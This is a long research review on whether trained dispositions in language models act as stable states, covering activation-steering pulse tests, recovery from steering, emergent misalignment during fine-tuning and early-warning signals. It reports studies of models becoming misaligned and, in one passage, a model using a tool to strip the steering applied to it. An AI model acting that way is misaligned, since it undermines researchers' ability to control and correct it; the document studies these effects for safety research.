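Activation steering suits a pulse test, in which an experimenter steers a model away from a trained trait for a few tokens, stops, and watches whether the trait comes back. Steering can be switched off between tokens and adds no outside text to the context, whereas a prompt's words stay there after the push ends. Most published experiments do something slightly different. Many steer through the whole answer, which is a press. Others steer briefly but track the activations through the layers instead of the behavior through the answer.

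*Chaos in reason* (2026) calls these two paths vertical and horizontal trajectories. A vertical trajectory follows one token's activations from layer to layer. A horizontal trajectory stays at one layer and follows the newest token as the model writes. The effect of a push can fade along one path and persist along the other, so a claim that the model recovered is hard to interpret without knowing which path the experimenter measured.

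### Circles through an activation

The most detailed study of the vertical path is the one by Finlayson and colleagues, which found regions where layers squeeze neighboring activations together. They began with a natural activation x, meaning one that occurs while the model processes real text, and chose a direction u at right angles to it. With x̂ as x scaled to length 1, the points

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

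form a circle that passes through x at θ = 0 and through its exact opposite at 180°. All the points have the same length, so only their direction varies. The researchers sent the circle through a block of layers and measured how fast the output moved as θ changed. Where the output moves fast, the layers spread neighboring points apart (expansion). Where it moves slowly, the points stay closer together than those elsewhere on the circle (compression). A basin is a slow stretch between two fast ones. Around natural activations, the fast stretches lay about 90° away on either side.

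Artificial activations can sit in slow stretches too. The researchers made some by drawing from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural ones, and others by shuffling each coordinate among natural activations. On a circle drawn through two natural activations, the speed peaked partway between them, forming a barrier, while two artificial activations generally shared one basin.

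The test used 128 fresh pairs in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen natural pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial one, so guessing would score 0.5.

They also looked at how activations change across layers. Natural activations usually get a little longer at each layer, while artificial ones often shrink. When the researchers inserted artificial activations into Llama 3.1 8B, their growth rate approached the natural one over the following layers. The researchers infer that the layers move them to more natural regions. This is a kind of error correction, but it doesn't establish that a pushed activation returns to the region where it started, because it may end up in a different natural region.

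Compression on these maps is also relative. If a block of layers doubles small distances inside a basin and multiplies them by six at the barrier, the map will show a clear basin even though a small push inside it doubles in size. The circles are therefore better evidence of where the boundaries are than of how fast an activation recovers. In some experiments, the researchers removed all the preceding text except its start marker, to isolate the parts of each layer that process a token by itself. Growth profiles looked similar with the text restored, but in ordinary use attention brings in information from earlier tokens at every layer, which could help or hinder recovery.

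### How large a push can the layers absorb?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured something closer to the width of a basin. They rotated an activation at an early layer by an increasing angle and recorded how far the activation near the end of the network moved from its usual position. It hardly moved at small angles. They call the angle at which the displacement crosses a threshold the plateau-breaking angle, which roughly measures the largest push the layers absorb.

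The result depends on the direction of the push. In all six models tested, activations tolerated less rotation towards a single concept, such as gender or sentiment, than towards a mixture of two concepts. The difference is small, since the fitted exponent of about 2.3 implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go about 5% further to break the plateau (2^(1/2 − 1/2.3) ≈ 1.05). But researchers usually build steering vectors for traits the same way as these concept directions, by subtracting average activations without the trait from average activations with it. If trait directions behave like these concept directions, the layers protect a disposition least against the pushes that affect it most.

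*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of this protection exists before a disposition is trained. In five of seven families of open models, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2, so if the two vectors are equally long, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.

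They then examined published checkpoints from throughout the training of three OLMo models. In the original OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, visible after 21%, and stronger later. It therefore arises in pretraining, before the model has been taught to refuse anything. A model that absorbs a push across its layers may be doing what any pretrained network of its kind does, and only a comparison with the pretrained version can show whether post-training added anything.

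### From one token to a refusal

Finlayson and colleagues came closest to studying a disposition when they mapped refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They defined the refusal direction as the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests, and drew expansion maps at every token of the model's answers. At many tokens, they found two basins along this direction. One contained the activations of an answer to "Why is the sky blue?", and the other contained those of a refusal to explain how to poison someone.

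Then they steered the question about the sky into the refusal basin, but only at the first token of the answer. The model refused, and later tokens also landed in the refusal basin without steering.

The two basins at a single token are not two stable states of a disposition. Barriers separate natural activations in general, and the same paper finds separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek, so a model has many basins unrelated to its character. Processing of an activation also ends at the last layer, and which basin the next token's activation falls into depends on that token's own input. A disposition is how often a model behaves a certain way across many prompts, which a map of one token in one answer cannot measure.

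The sustained refusal adds an example of the horizontal path. The push lasted only one token, but its effect continued under the same weights and question. This resembles what ecologists describe when a system does not recover after a push. Each token of the refusal makes another refusing token more likely, and this kind of feedback can hold a system in a second state.

A less interesting explanation is that the vector chose only the first word, and the model then continued as texts with that opening usually do. Qi and colleagues had made nearly all of a pretrained model's answers harmless without steering, just by opening them with an apology. Starting the answer with the same word, without steering, would test this explanation. The refusal also fails the turnover rule, because its opening words stay in the context until the answer ends. Asking a second harmless question after those words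 had dropped out of the context would show whether the model was still in a refusing state.

### The effect of one steered token

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied brief steering across four models and five tasks, including safety, politeness and the format of a final answer. They steered only one or five tokens, starting from the last token of the prompt. This often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to general ability. In the formatting tasks, the effect appeared in the final answer, after the model had written out its reasoning.

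The effects of these pulses clearly last after the pulses end, but the experiment was designed to find ways to control the model's behavior. For each duration in their first comparison, the researchers chose the strength that changed behavior most while keeping at least 80% of the model's general ability. This procedure discards weaker pulses, from which a model might have recovered.

A short pulse can also be stronger than it looks. For a single attention head, Zhu and Zhu derive the strength β that one steered token needs to stand in for many tokens steered at strength λ:

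β = λ × (attention to all the steered tokens) / (attention to the one token)

If a later token gives 60% of its attention to the steered tokens and 5% to one of them, steering that one token alone takes 12 times the strength to match the effect of steering them all. So comparing "one token" with "every token" at different strengths does not compare a small push with a large one.

Zhu and Zhu leave open whether a hidden state or the words the model has written carry the effect forward. Earlier tokens can influence later ones by two routes, the text itself and the attention cache, where each layer stores a record of every earlier token, called its keys and values, for later tokens to use. A vector added at one token changes that token's cache entries above the steered layer. Later tokens keep drawing on those entries, so a pulse can still have a weak effect after it ends. *KV Cache Steering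 for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses the cache route by editing the cache once, after the model has processed the prompt, and letting every later token attend to the edited entries.

*VERS* (2026) describes a way to separate the routes. At each paragraph break, its method steers a 1.7-billion-parameter model away from self-doubt, which shortens the model's reasoning on math problems. The researchers ran 789 answers written under steering (1.93 million tokens) through the model with and without the edits. Immediately after an edit, the typical token's probability differed by a factor of 793 between the two runs. Everywhere else, where the edits could act only through the cache, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

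In that case, nearly all of the effect came through the text. The test covered only one small model and one vector that acts on a narrow habit, so a vector for honesty or cruelty might leave more of its effect in the cache. The same method works for any vector.

The size of the push also matters. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared working steering vectors with the changes that occur naturally when a model does the same task. A vector that made Qwen put verbs in the past tense was 77 times as long as the median natural change, and one that made Llama translate into Spanish was 26 times as long. Scaled down to natural size, neither vector had much effect. Both cases were selected because steering worked well in them. A model that fails to recover from such a large push might still recover from every disturbance it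 would meet in ordinary use.

### Going back on topic under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recover while their activations are still being pushed. They gave five models 38 everyday requests, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or calculate a probability. At every token of the answer, they added the direction of an unrelated feature, found with a sparse autoencoder, to the model's activations. They tuned each feature's strength so that the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. A second model split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model openly started over, and scored each attempt.

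In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain probability while the researchers boosted a feature for body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability. The score rose from 0 to 75, falling short of 100 partly because the corrected answer included Snell's law, which is from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved in about half of those, for an explicit recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. Without steering, none of the models started over in 7,892 trials. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off topic raised Llama-3.3-70B's recovery rate to 14.8%. Without that instruction, vectors made from Wikipedia articles instead of autoencoder features gave a rate of 3.6%, similar to the original 3.8%.

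Recovery was most common at strengths slightly below the tuned level, because a weak push leaves nothing to correct and a strong one reduces the answer to repetition. A press, or sustained push, changes the conditions under which the system runs, so we can't treat the strength at which recovery stops as the edge of a basin. In the cubic equation, this corresponds to changing r. If r then stays at its new value, a system with one state variable moves to its new resting point and stays there. A return in the middle of an answer therefore means that some other variable has also changed.

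The controls show that the variable is the text. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers, gave them to the same model as the start of its answer, and let it continue without steering. The model tried to correct itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those attempts succeeded. When steering continued on the same requests, it tried in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the attempts succeeded. So off-topic text is enough to trigger a correction attempt, and steering makes attempts rarer and less successful.

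The researchers present this as a control, but it is also the closest thing in their paper to a pulse test. The model writes the first part of the answer under steering. Steering then stops, and the model recomputes its cache from the text alone. At least 86% of the answers still contained no explicit correction. Some of these may have returned to the question without saying so, which the scoring does not count. The researchers tried a judge that looked for this silent recovery, but it gave high scores to many answers in which a human rater saw little recovery.

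In a further control, the researchers tested why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, even though the steering continues. They compared three kinds of steered text, using 447 answers in which the model had recovered.

| Text scored | Mean relevance score |
|---|---|
| Steered answer with no on-topic opening | 8.7 |
| Steered continuation of an on-topic opening of matched length | 30.4 |
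| What the model wrote after its own correction | 54.5 |

On-topic text therefore explains about half of the improvement (21.7 of 45.8 points). McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms it triggers. Selection could also explain part of the rest, because they chose the 447 answers whose later attempts had scored higher than the first, whereas the continuations in the middle row were newly generated and not selected by score.

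Some evidence suggests that processes inside the model contribute to recovery. Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while switching off similar random features did not lower it. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it start over more often, but each restart was no more likely to succeed.

All of this evidence concerns the topic of an answer. The user's question stays in the context and shows the right topic, so the model can return to it regardless of its post-training. A model steered towards cruelty has no such reminder unless its instructions mention kindness. The study also tested steering only with irrelevant concepts, and leaves steering towards harmful content or away from honesty to future work.

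### Traits that barely move

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, built vectors for 53 character traits and applied them as a sustained push, at increasing strength, to Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rises by no more than 10 points at full strength. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or collaborative, were natural in both models.

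Such traits would look immovable even if the model held them weakly, because the researchers pushed each one only upwards, and a trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points. One has to steer the model away from a default to test whether it resists change, and then stop steering to test whether it recovers.

A trait that starts near zero has plenty of room to rise, so a small response tells us more. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering raised an anti-social trait from 7.7 to only 12.6 out of 100, while carelessness rose by 81 points. *PERSONA* attributes the difference to safety training, but a poor vector would give the same result. Zeng and colleagues could not build an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b with the standard method because the model refused to write the examples. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model did bring out the trait in the original, so the first failure was not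 evidence that the model resists steering.

A model can also act to end a push. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), OLMo-2-32B had a tool that removed any steering in place. It called the tool on about 35% of turns under full-strength steering towards negative valence (roughly, towards things going badly), compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% with random vectors. The model's behavior after the call is no better a test of recovery than its behavior after a villain prompt is deleted, because in both cases the push is gone. The tool also makes the steering depend on the model's behavior, so the steering is no longer a driver in the ecologists' sense. An experimenter who wants a clean press has to withhold such tools.

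### A pulse test for a trained trait

Kaplanski observed that researchers had described attractor-like behavior in text loops without systematically measuring how the response depends on the size of a push. The same gap exists for steering. An experiment to fill it would steer a model away from a trained trait for about 20 tokens, at a series of increasing strengths. It would measure the return time, which is the number of tokens until half of the displacement is gone, and the largest push from which the trait still returns.

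The earlier equations show why both are useful. The two-state system dx/dt = x − x³ and the one-state system dx/dt = −2(x − 1) both have a stable state at x = 1 and recover from small pushes at the same rate. The table gives the time each takes to return to x = 0.9 after a downward push.

| Size of push | Two stable states | One stable state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
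| 0.99 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | never | 1.2 |

If a system has one stable state, its return time barely rises as the push gets stronger. If it has two, return time rises steeply near the edge of the basin, and the system does not return when pushed past that edge. An experiment that uses only one push strength would miss this pattern.

#### Three models to compare

The test needs two controls. The first is the trained model's base model, the version from which trait training began. If the base model returns to its own usual rate just as quickly after the same push, the recovery is a general property of the network. The second is that base model with a system prompt telling it to have the trait. The prompt stays in the context and pulls the model back toward the trait at every token, so the prompted model should recover from some pushes without any trait training. Training has added stability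 only if the trained model recovers from larger pushes than the prompted one.

*Open Character Training* (2025) similarly compared the robustness of characters produced by training, system prompts and steering. It used a classifier to check whether the character was still recognizable in answers to adversarial prompts. The pulse test would use steering to disturb a character rather than to create one.

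The trained and prompted models should start with the same rate of the trait, ideally around 80%, so that the rate can rise or fall. Given what Shih and colleagues found, the strength of the push should be a multiple of the natural variation along the vector. The experimenter should also report how far each strength moves the behavior while steering is on, because the same vector may affect one model less than the other.

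#### Four versions of each conversation

To find out what carries a lasting effect, the experimenter can separate the text from the cache.

| Version | Text from the steered tokens | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | Written under steering | Left as steering made it |
| Clean cache | Written under steering | Recomputed without steering |
| Cache only | Written without steering | Steered while the model processes that text |
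| Control | Written without steering | Never steered |

After the pulse, all four versions continue with the same neutral messages, and the experimenter measures the trait in copies that are then discarded, as in the push-and-release test for prompts. The remaining displacement is the difference from the control. If it persists with a clean cache, the words written during the pulse are sustaining it, and the test should run until they have left the context. If it persists only in the versions with a steered cache, the push is still acting through the cache.

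Some pushes will make the model incoherent, so the analysis should exclude incoherent answers and report how many there were at each strength. Pushing with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would cause. If the disposition has two basins, the conversations that don't recover should all settle at about the same new level of the trait, however far the push went past the edge of the first basin. If their final level instead changes gradually with the strength of the push, the model is staying where the push left it.

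With 100 conversations per version, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points when rates are near 50%. Testing six strengths on three models, with one shared control per model, takes 5,700 conversations, which is practical for an open model of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

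## Are there warning signs before a disposition changes?

Developers who fine-tune a model usually learn that its disposition has changed only when its behavior changes. Critical slowing down and flickering might give them earlier warning. As in ecology, neither sign is of much use until an experimenter has shown that a second stable state exists.

Ordinary fine-tuning also breaks a condition of the theory. Critical slowing down happens when a system stays near its stable state while the driver moves slowly towards a threshold. In most experiments on emergent misalignment, the share of bad examples jumps from 0% to 100% at the first step, so if there is a fold, the run starts beyond it. If x starts at −1 in the cubic equation and r jumps to 0.4, just past the fold at 0.385, x takes about 19 time units to reach +1 and spends most of them near −0.58, where the stable state disappeared. If r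 jumps to 1 instead, x reaches +1 in about 2 units. A long flat stretch before a sudden rise can therefore occur after the old state has vanished. To look for critical slowing down, the experimenter has to raise the share of bad examples in small steps.

### Timing the recovery

The most direct sign is how quickly the model recovers from a small push. At each step of the sweep, once behavior has settled, the experimenter makes two copies of the model. One copy trains on a small, fixed dose of data that opposes its disposition, perhaps eight examples of risky advice if the model is still aligned. Both copies then train on the current mix, with the same examples in the same order so that much of the noise cancels. The experimenter counts the steps until the gap between the copies' behavior halves. If the aligned state is approaching a fold, this half-life should lengthen from one level of the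 sweep to the next. Halving the dose should not change the half-life. If it does, the push was too large for the theory to apply.

The size of the gap is a poor measure of stability. In the formula from Huang and colleagues, one update changes the share of aligned answers S by an amount proportional to S(1 − S). The same eight examples can therefore move a model 25 times as far at S = 50% as at S = 99%, even if its stability is the same. Converting the shares to log odds removes the S(1 − S) factor. The formula also multiplies every change by the learning rate, so the experimenter has to keep that rate constant. If a schedule lowers it, recovery takes more steps.

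Measuring a gap between rates of 5% and 10% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,400 sampled answers from each copy. Tracking the probability that each copy assigns to a fixed set of harmful answers would take less compute.

*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* proposes a related experiment: perturb successive checkpoints of one training run and measure how long the effect lasts. The paper predicts a kink in that duration at a particular threshold but reports no measurements. The realignment experiments by Wang and colleagues can't show how recovery changes over the course of training, because they started from finished models.

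### Reading a training curve

Measuring variance and autocorrelation requires only repeated scores during training. Suppose each step removes a fraction ηk of any displacement and adds random noise proportional to η, where η is the learning rate and k is the strength of the pull back. The table starts from ηk = 0.01 and checkpoints 25 steps apart.

| Change | Autocorrelation between checkpoints | Variance relative to the start |
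|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 1 |
| Pull falls to a tenth, as near a fold | 0.98 | 10 |
| Learning rate falls to a tenth | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Scoring noise with four times the original variance | 0.16 | 5 |

A falling learning rate raises autocorrelation exactly as much as a weakening pull does, so an ordinary schedule would cause a false alarm if autocorrelation were the only indicator. Variance distinguishes the two. Scoring noise lowers autocorrelation and can hide real slowing, because its errors are independent from one checkpoint to the next. This noise also grows with the misalignment rate. With 400 answers per checkpoint, sampling alone produces 16 times as much variance at a rate of 20% as at 1%, so variance rises even when the rate increases smoothly.

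Momentum can also correlate scores from nearby steps. Optimizers such as AdamW typically keep 90% of their running average of gradients from one step to the next, so 81% of a chance push remains after two steps and 7% after 25. Widely spaced checkpoints avoid this but leave few data points. Rao and colleagues scored every 25th step, which gives about 28 scores in each phase and a standard error of roughly 0.19 for the autocorrelation. Training many copies and comparing them at the same step would work better, as it did with yeast. Pollanen found high variance across seeds in only one setting, so that result can't show whether variance rises before a change.

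*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (2019) treats the opposite signs, falling variance and autocorrelation, as a warning too. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which direction counts as a warning, because otherwise almost any trend would count.

### Flickering needs an order in time

Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer to some question 20% of the time. Fifty samples will contain about ten misaligned answers scattered among the good ones. Each sample starts from the same prompt, so the answers are independent draws from a mixture, though they can look like a system flickering between two states. Neighboring answers differ 32% of the time on average (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), whether or not they are shuffled. A flickering system stays in each state for a while, so its neighboring values differ much less often, and shuffling makes them differ more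 often.

Flickering during training would mean that the share of misaligned responses jumps back and forth between two levels, say 2% and 40%, and stays at each for several checkpoints while the data mix is fixed. In a conversation, it would mean that long runs of good turns alternate with long runs of bad ones while the user's messages stay neutral. If the user's tone varies, the model may only be reacting to it.

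High learning rates can produce behavior that resembles flickering. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained small transformers to track the depth of nested parentheses. At the highest learning rate, accuracy rose and fell rapidly instead of settling, so Xu required it to exceed 98% in three evaluations in a row. Overshooting could cause this even if there is only one valley. If ηk is 1.9, each step multiplies the displacement by −0.9, and the model swings from one side of the valley to the other. These swings are regular, while a flickering system stays in each state for a random length of time.

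Nobody appears to have measured any of these signs for a trained disposition. No published study reports recovery times at successive checkpoints, tests whether a behavior score becomes more variable or more autocorrelated as the data mix approaches a threshold, or demonstrates flickering under a fixed mix.

*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) reports the closest measurement, though it concerns grammar. It tracks how the probability of a proper noun changes along generated text at different sampling temperatures, which set how randomly the model picks each token. In an untrained model, the probability settles quickly at every temperature. After 512 training steps, it settles at different values for low and high temperatures and takes longest at intermediate ones, which suggests critical slowing down. The same method could track a score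 for harmful content while varying the strength of an instruction instead of the temperature.

### A sharp turn in a small adapter

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known candidate for a warning sign inside the model, a phase change in which a rank-1 adapter learns its direction for misalignment. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, the change appears in both the weights and the misaligned behavior.

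Rao and colleagues measured such turns using a method from Turner's team. They calculated the cosine of the angle between v_{t+5} − v_t and v_{t−5} − v_t, where v_t is the adapter's vector at step t. The result is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns a right angle, and +1 if it doubles back. They ignored movements shorter than 0.0035 to exclude noise.

This threshold doesn't remove every false turn. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated random movements are nearly at right angles, so their cosine is also near 0. The cosine can therefore rise from −1 towards 0 because the model has learned most of its data and noise now dominates the updates. Momentum has the opposite effect, since it carries each movement into the next and makes the path look straighter.

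They report that the sharpest early turn did not match the rise in misalignment, but they compare a turn from the rank-1 run with a misalignment curve from the rank-32 run, which weakens the finding. The many turns in later phases are better evidence against the signal. They grew larger from one phase to the next whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so an alarm based on them would have gone off constantly.

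Even a reliable turn might come too late to be a warning, because learning the direction for misalignment is already part of the change. The size of the gradient may give an earlier warning. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* describes work by Arnold and Lörch in which the gradient peaked well before behavior changed. A single S-shaped curve could produce the same delay, as with the toxic feature in GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues saw no clear peak in their gradients apart from one spike around step 200, which they regard as spurious.

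### Variability across and within personas

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, studied variability in behavior. They propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. Their models played 100 characters, one of them a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. From the ratings they computed two scores:

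S = the standard deviation of the characters' mean ratings, averaged over statements

R = 1 / (the standard deviation of repeated ratings, averaged over characters and statements)

Fine-tuning on insecure code raised S by an average of 70% and lowered R by 75% across four model families. The models also chose extreme ratings more often. In GPT-4o, the share of 0s and 5s rose from 19% to 73%, while fine-tuning on secure code raised it to 48%. The insecure models showed no detectable loss on a general knowledge test, and GPT-4o answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple test of following the rating instructions. In an earlier version for the ICML 2026 conference, Costa and Vicente tested a different set of four models and reported changes of 55% and 65%.

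R looks unsuitable as a warning sign of misalignment, because it also fell by 60% after training on secure code. In two Qwen models, it fell by 26% after training on good medical advice, compared with 38% to 47% after training on harmful data. A threshold that separates these runs would have to lie between 26% and 38%, and that narrow range may differ in another model. S is more specific, since it fell slightly after good medical advice and rose after bad medical, financial and sports advice. However, it rose by only 4% to 16%, and several of these increases were small compared with their standard errors. Larger increases in S accompanied larger drops in alignment (r = 0.90 and 0.96), though each correlation rests on four datasets.

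R reflects independent draws from one finished model and S compares different prompts, so neither measures movement around a stable state over time, which is the variance ecologists track. The scores might still change before open misalignment does. Costa and Vicente measured them only after training and suggest tracking them during training as future work, which would take 30,000 short answers per checkpoint.

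An internal measure would take less compute. Researchers ran 1,000 character descriptions through Qwen3-235B, recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, and calculated the participation ratio (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the main directions in which the activations differ. The ratio estimates how many directions the variation is spread across. In the final layer, it was 10.5% lower in the insecure model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the secure model. With only one training run per condition, the difference could be partly due to chance.

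### Judging a warning sign

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, argues that a warning sign should come with a lead time, a false-alarm rate measured on runs where the change never happens, and a blind test on new runs. Howe applied this standard to induction, a model's ability to continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. A component that attends to the previous token forms before induction appears. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, when this component formed predicted when induction would appear (rank correlation 0.977), with a median lead of 975 steps. Training loss ranked the runs equally well but only 50 steps ahead, so it mostly detected a change already in progress.

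Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and blocked induction from forming. The warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. Requiring a weak behavioral signal to accompany the sign removed the false alarms. In other tests, halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the warning time, so a warning time measured in one training setup may not apply to another.

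Spectral signs summarize how variation spreads over many directions and are meant to detect something closer to critical slowing down. Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer (2026) derived a spectral heat capacity from a "2-datapoint reduced density matrix", an object borrowed from quantum physics. In physics, heat capacity is proportional to the variance of a system's energy and rises sharply near many continuous transitions. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* describes their measure as an early warning of second-order (continuous) transitions through critical slowing down. Howe says that Hennick and Corlouer tested it in four settings but reported no lead times, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler signs.

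Those omissions matter because spectral signs can fail in ways that only control runs reveal. Howe built a different spectral detector that seemed to predict grokking, the sudden generalization of a network long after it has memorized its training data, 34,200 steps ahead. In a test with conditions fixed beforehand, it gave false alarms and mostly detected the experimenter's interventions. *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) reports a detector that fired in none of three control runs when it averaged over 20 epochs, but in all three when it averaged over 5 or 10.

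Xu measured how much the result of two updates depends on their order. This measure rose before grokking in all 15 runs that generalized on a parenthesis task, and in 11 of 12 runs on a task of translating commands into actions. For the second task, Xu fitted how many steps ahead the rise came as 0.149 × T^1.18, where T is the number of steps before generalization. But for a run that generalizes after 115,000 steps, this gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, so the warning would have to come before training began. The measure may be a good sign of grokking, but it isn't a sign of critical slowing down, because it tracks growing curvature, whereas near a fold the curvature in the critical direction shrinks towards zero.

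### Made-up facts before malice

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) give the most detailed record of a disposition changing during fine-tuning in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or math data with no, mild or strong errors. Every two training steps, a judge scored the model from 0 to 100 for fabricating facts and for "evil", meaning an active intent to harm or manipulate.

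With flawed medical data, the fabrication score began to rise at step 2 and peaked near 95, while the evil score began to rise at steps 14 to 16 and peaked near 40. Park and colleagues recommend fabrication as an early warning, with a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints (36 to 44 steps). That lead is hard to reconcile with the onsets they report, which are only 12 to 14 steps apart.

The math runs are a useful control, though Park and colleagues present them mainly as evidence that subjects differ. Fabrication rose above 60 in those runs too, but the evil score stayed below 1, so by Howe's standard the warning failed in one of the two subjects. Flawed medical answers also teach fabrication directly, while malice has to generalize from them, so the order in which the two scores rise may simply reflect what a model learns first. A developer could still use the rise in fabrication to stop a medical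 run early, but it doesn't show whether the aligned state was losing stability.

### Do discontinuous changes give no warning?

In *Entropy Collapse*, Truong and Truong (2025) argue that watching for slower recovery from disturbances is pointless in many AI systems. They study a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Each generation raises every token's probability to the power α and rescales, which favors tokens that are already common, and mixes in a fraction β of evenly distributed outside data. Above the threshold α = 1/(1 − β), the output collapses onto a few tokens. They call this transition first-order, meaning discontinuous, and claim that recovery times stay finite right up to the threshold and give no warning.

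The paper's own proof contradicts this. It shows that each generation multiplies a small departure from the even distribution by (1 − β)α, which reaches 1 at the threshold. With β = 0.003, a small departure halves in about 6 generations at α = 0.9, 53 at α = 0.99 and 231 at α = 1, so critical slowing down does occur before this discontinuous collapse. The paper also classes folds as second-order transitions, but the state jumps at a fold, and the earlier derivation shows that the recovery rate falls to zero as the fold approaches.

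The claim does hold when strong noise makes a system jump early. In the cubic equation, this can happen at r = 0, where each state still recovers at its full rate of 2. So whether a discontinuous change gives warning depends on both the noise and the kind of transition.

Truong and Truong also report hysteresis in a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. When α was between 97% and 100% of the threshold, the output could be either diverse or collapsed, depending on the model's past. The model was trained on its own output, which creates feedback that ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset lacks. A developer who trains a model on its own answers therefore has more reason than most to measure recovery times. Larger batches during those measurements would reduce the noise and make an early jump less likely.
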